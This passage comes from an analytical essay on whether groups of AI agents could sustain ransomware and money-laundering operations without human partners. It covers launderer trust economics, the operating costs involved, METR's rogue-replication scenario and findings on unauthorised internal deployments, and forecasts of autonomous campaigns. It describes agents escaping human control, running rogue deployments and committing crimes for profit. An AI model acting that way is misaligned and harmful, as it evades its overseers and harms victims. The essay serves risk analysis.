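The usual reply is that an agent could hire people or buy the service. This is a strong argument because human criminals already do so. Some of Conti's programmers did not know who they worked for, and 20 ransomware groups used AudiA6 to launder money. A launderer might never learn that a customer was an AI agent. "Without a human partner" therefore has two meanings. A group of agents might have no human directing it or sharing in the proceeds, but still pay people for particular services. A group that dealt with no humans at all would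 be much harder to sustain.

Buying the service again requires trust, because a launderer can keep a customer's deposit instead of returning it. The launderer makes more money by staying honest only if its commissions on future deposits would be worth more than the money it would return from this one. The same reasoning applies to a ransomware group that might steal an affiliate's share. At AudiA6's highest commission of 10%, future deposits have to be worth more than nine times the one the launderer could steal, and at 3%, more than 32 times. A group that its AI provider could shut down tomorrow can't promise much future business, although a launderer with other customers may stay honest to keep them.

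A group of agents might also need to launder less money. Much of the demand for ordinary money comes from people who want to buy food, cars and houses. Agents mainly need servers and computing power, and some sellers accept cryptocurrency. Ee and colleagues found that these sellers offer far less computing power than large cloud companies do, but expected the amount to grow. A person who owns the agents and wants to spend the profits would still need a launderer.

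Such a group needs little money to keep running. The retail attacker spent an estimated $12,000 to $18,000 on AI models in seven weeks. If laundering took a 10% commission, the group would need proceeds of $13,300 to $20,000 to cover that bill. One victim paid The Gentlemen $190,000. Earning enough is therefore probably easier than receiving the money safely and keeping the accounts and machines it pays for.

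### Could a group of agents support itself?

In 2024, METR described a version of this possibility, a "rogue replication" scenario in which AI agents escape human control, earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more copies of themselves. The scenario predates the intrusions of 2025 and 2026, in which agents did much of the technical work but people remained involved.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) has since examined a related danger inside AI companies, using access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, running without the company's permission. Supporting a criminal group is a different problem, because agents inside an AI company already have access to computing power that someone else pays for and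 don't have to rent servers, pass identity checks or launder money.

Ee and colleagues think that AI systems able to run whole campaigns could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They base this on tests of how long a task models can complete, which doubled every seven months for software tasks and every eight for hacking tasks. They call the forecast a naive extrapolation and acknowledge that the tests may not represent real operations. Doubling every eight months would multiply task length by about 23 in three years, but completing longer programming tasks doesn't show that an agent can keep a bank account open or find a money launderer who won't steal the proceeds.

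They also distinguish a tool that an attacker directs from a system that has escaped its owner. They expect states to be the most likely early users, and consider a self-sustaining rogue system more speculative. Early versions might run out of money or computing power before doing much damage. If later ones could earn enough to cover their costs, police might limit their numbers without eliminating them, as they do with cybercriminals.

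In the Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. An article in Just Security about the IAPS research therefore goes too far in calling it the first known large campaign that an AI system mainly planned and executed. The campaign is good evidence that agents can do an operator's tasks, but only weak evidence that they can work without human managers.

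Skeptics doubt that systems like these can work without any human judgment. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that unchecked errors pass from one agent to the next, and that checking each part can't replace checking the whole system. It also argues that information about the consequences has to reach someone who can act on it. This objection is strongest for espionage, where a plausible but false document could mislead a government and the agents may have no way to find out. Theft is easier to check, because the agents can see whether the money arrived. A criminal can also accept many failed attempts if each costs $25, so a group of agents could become profitable while still too unreliable for an intelligence service.
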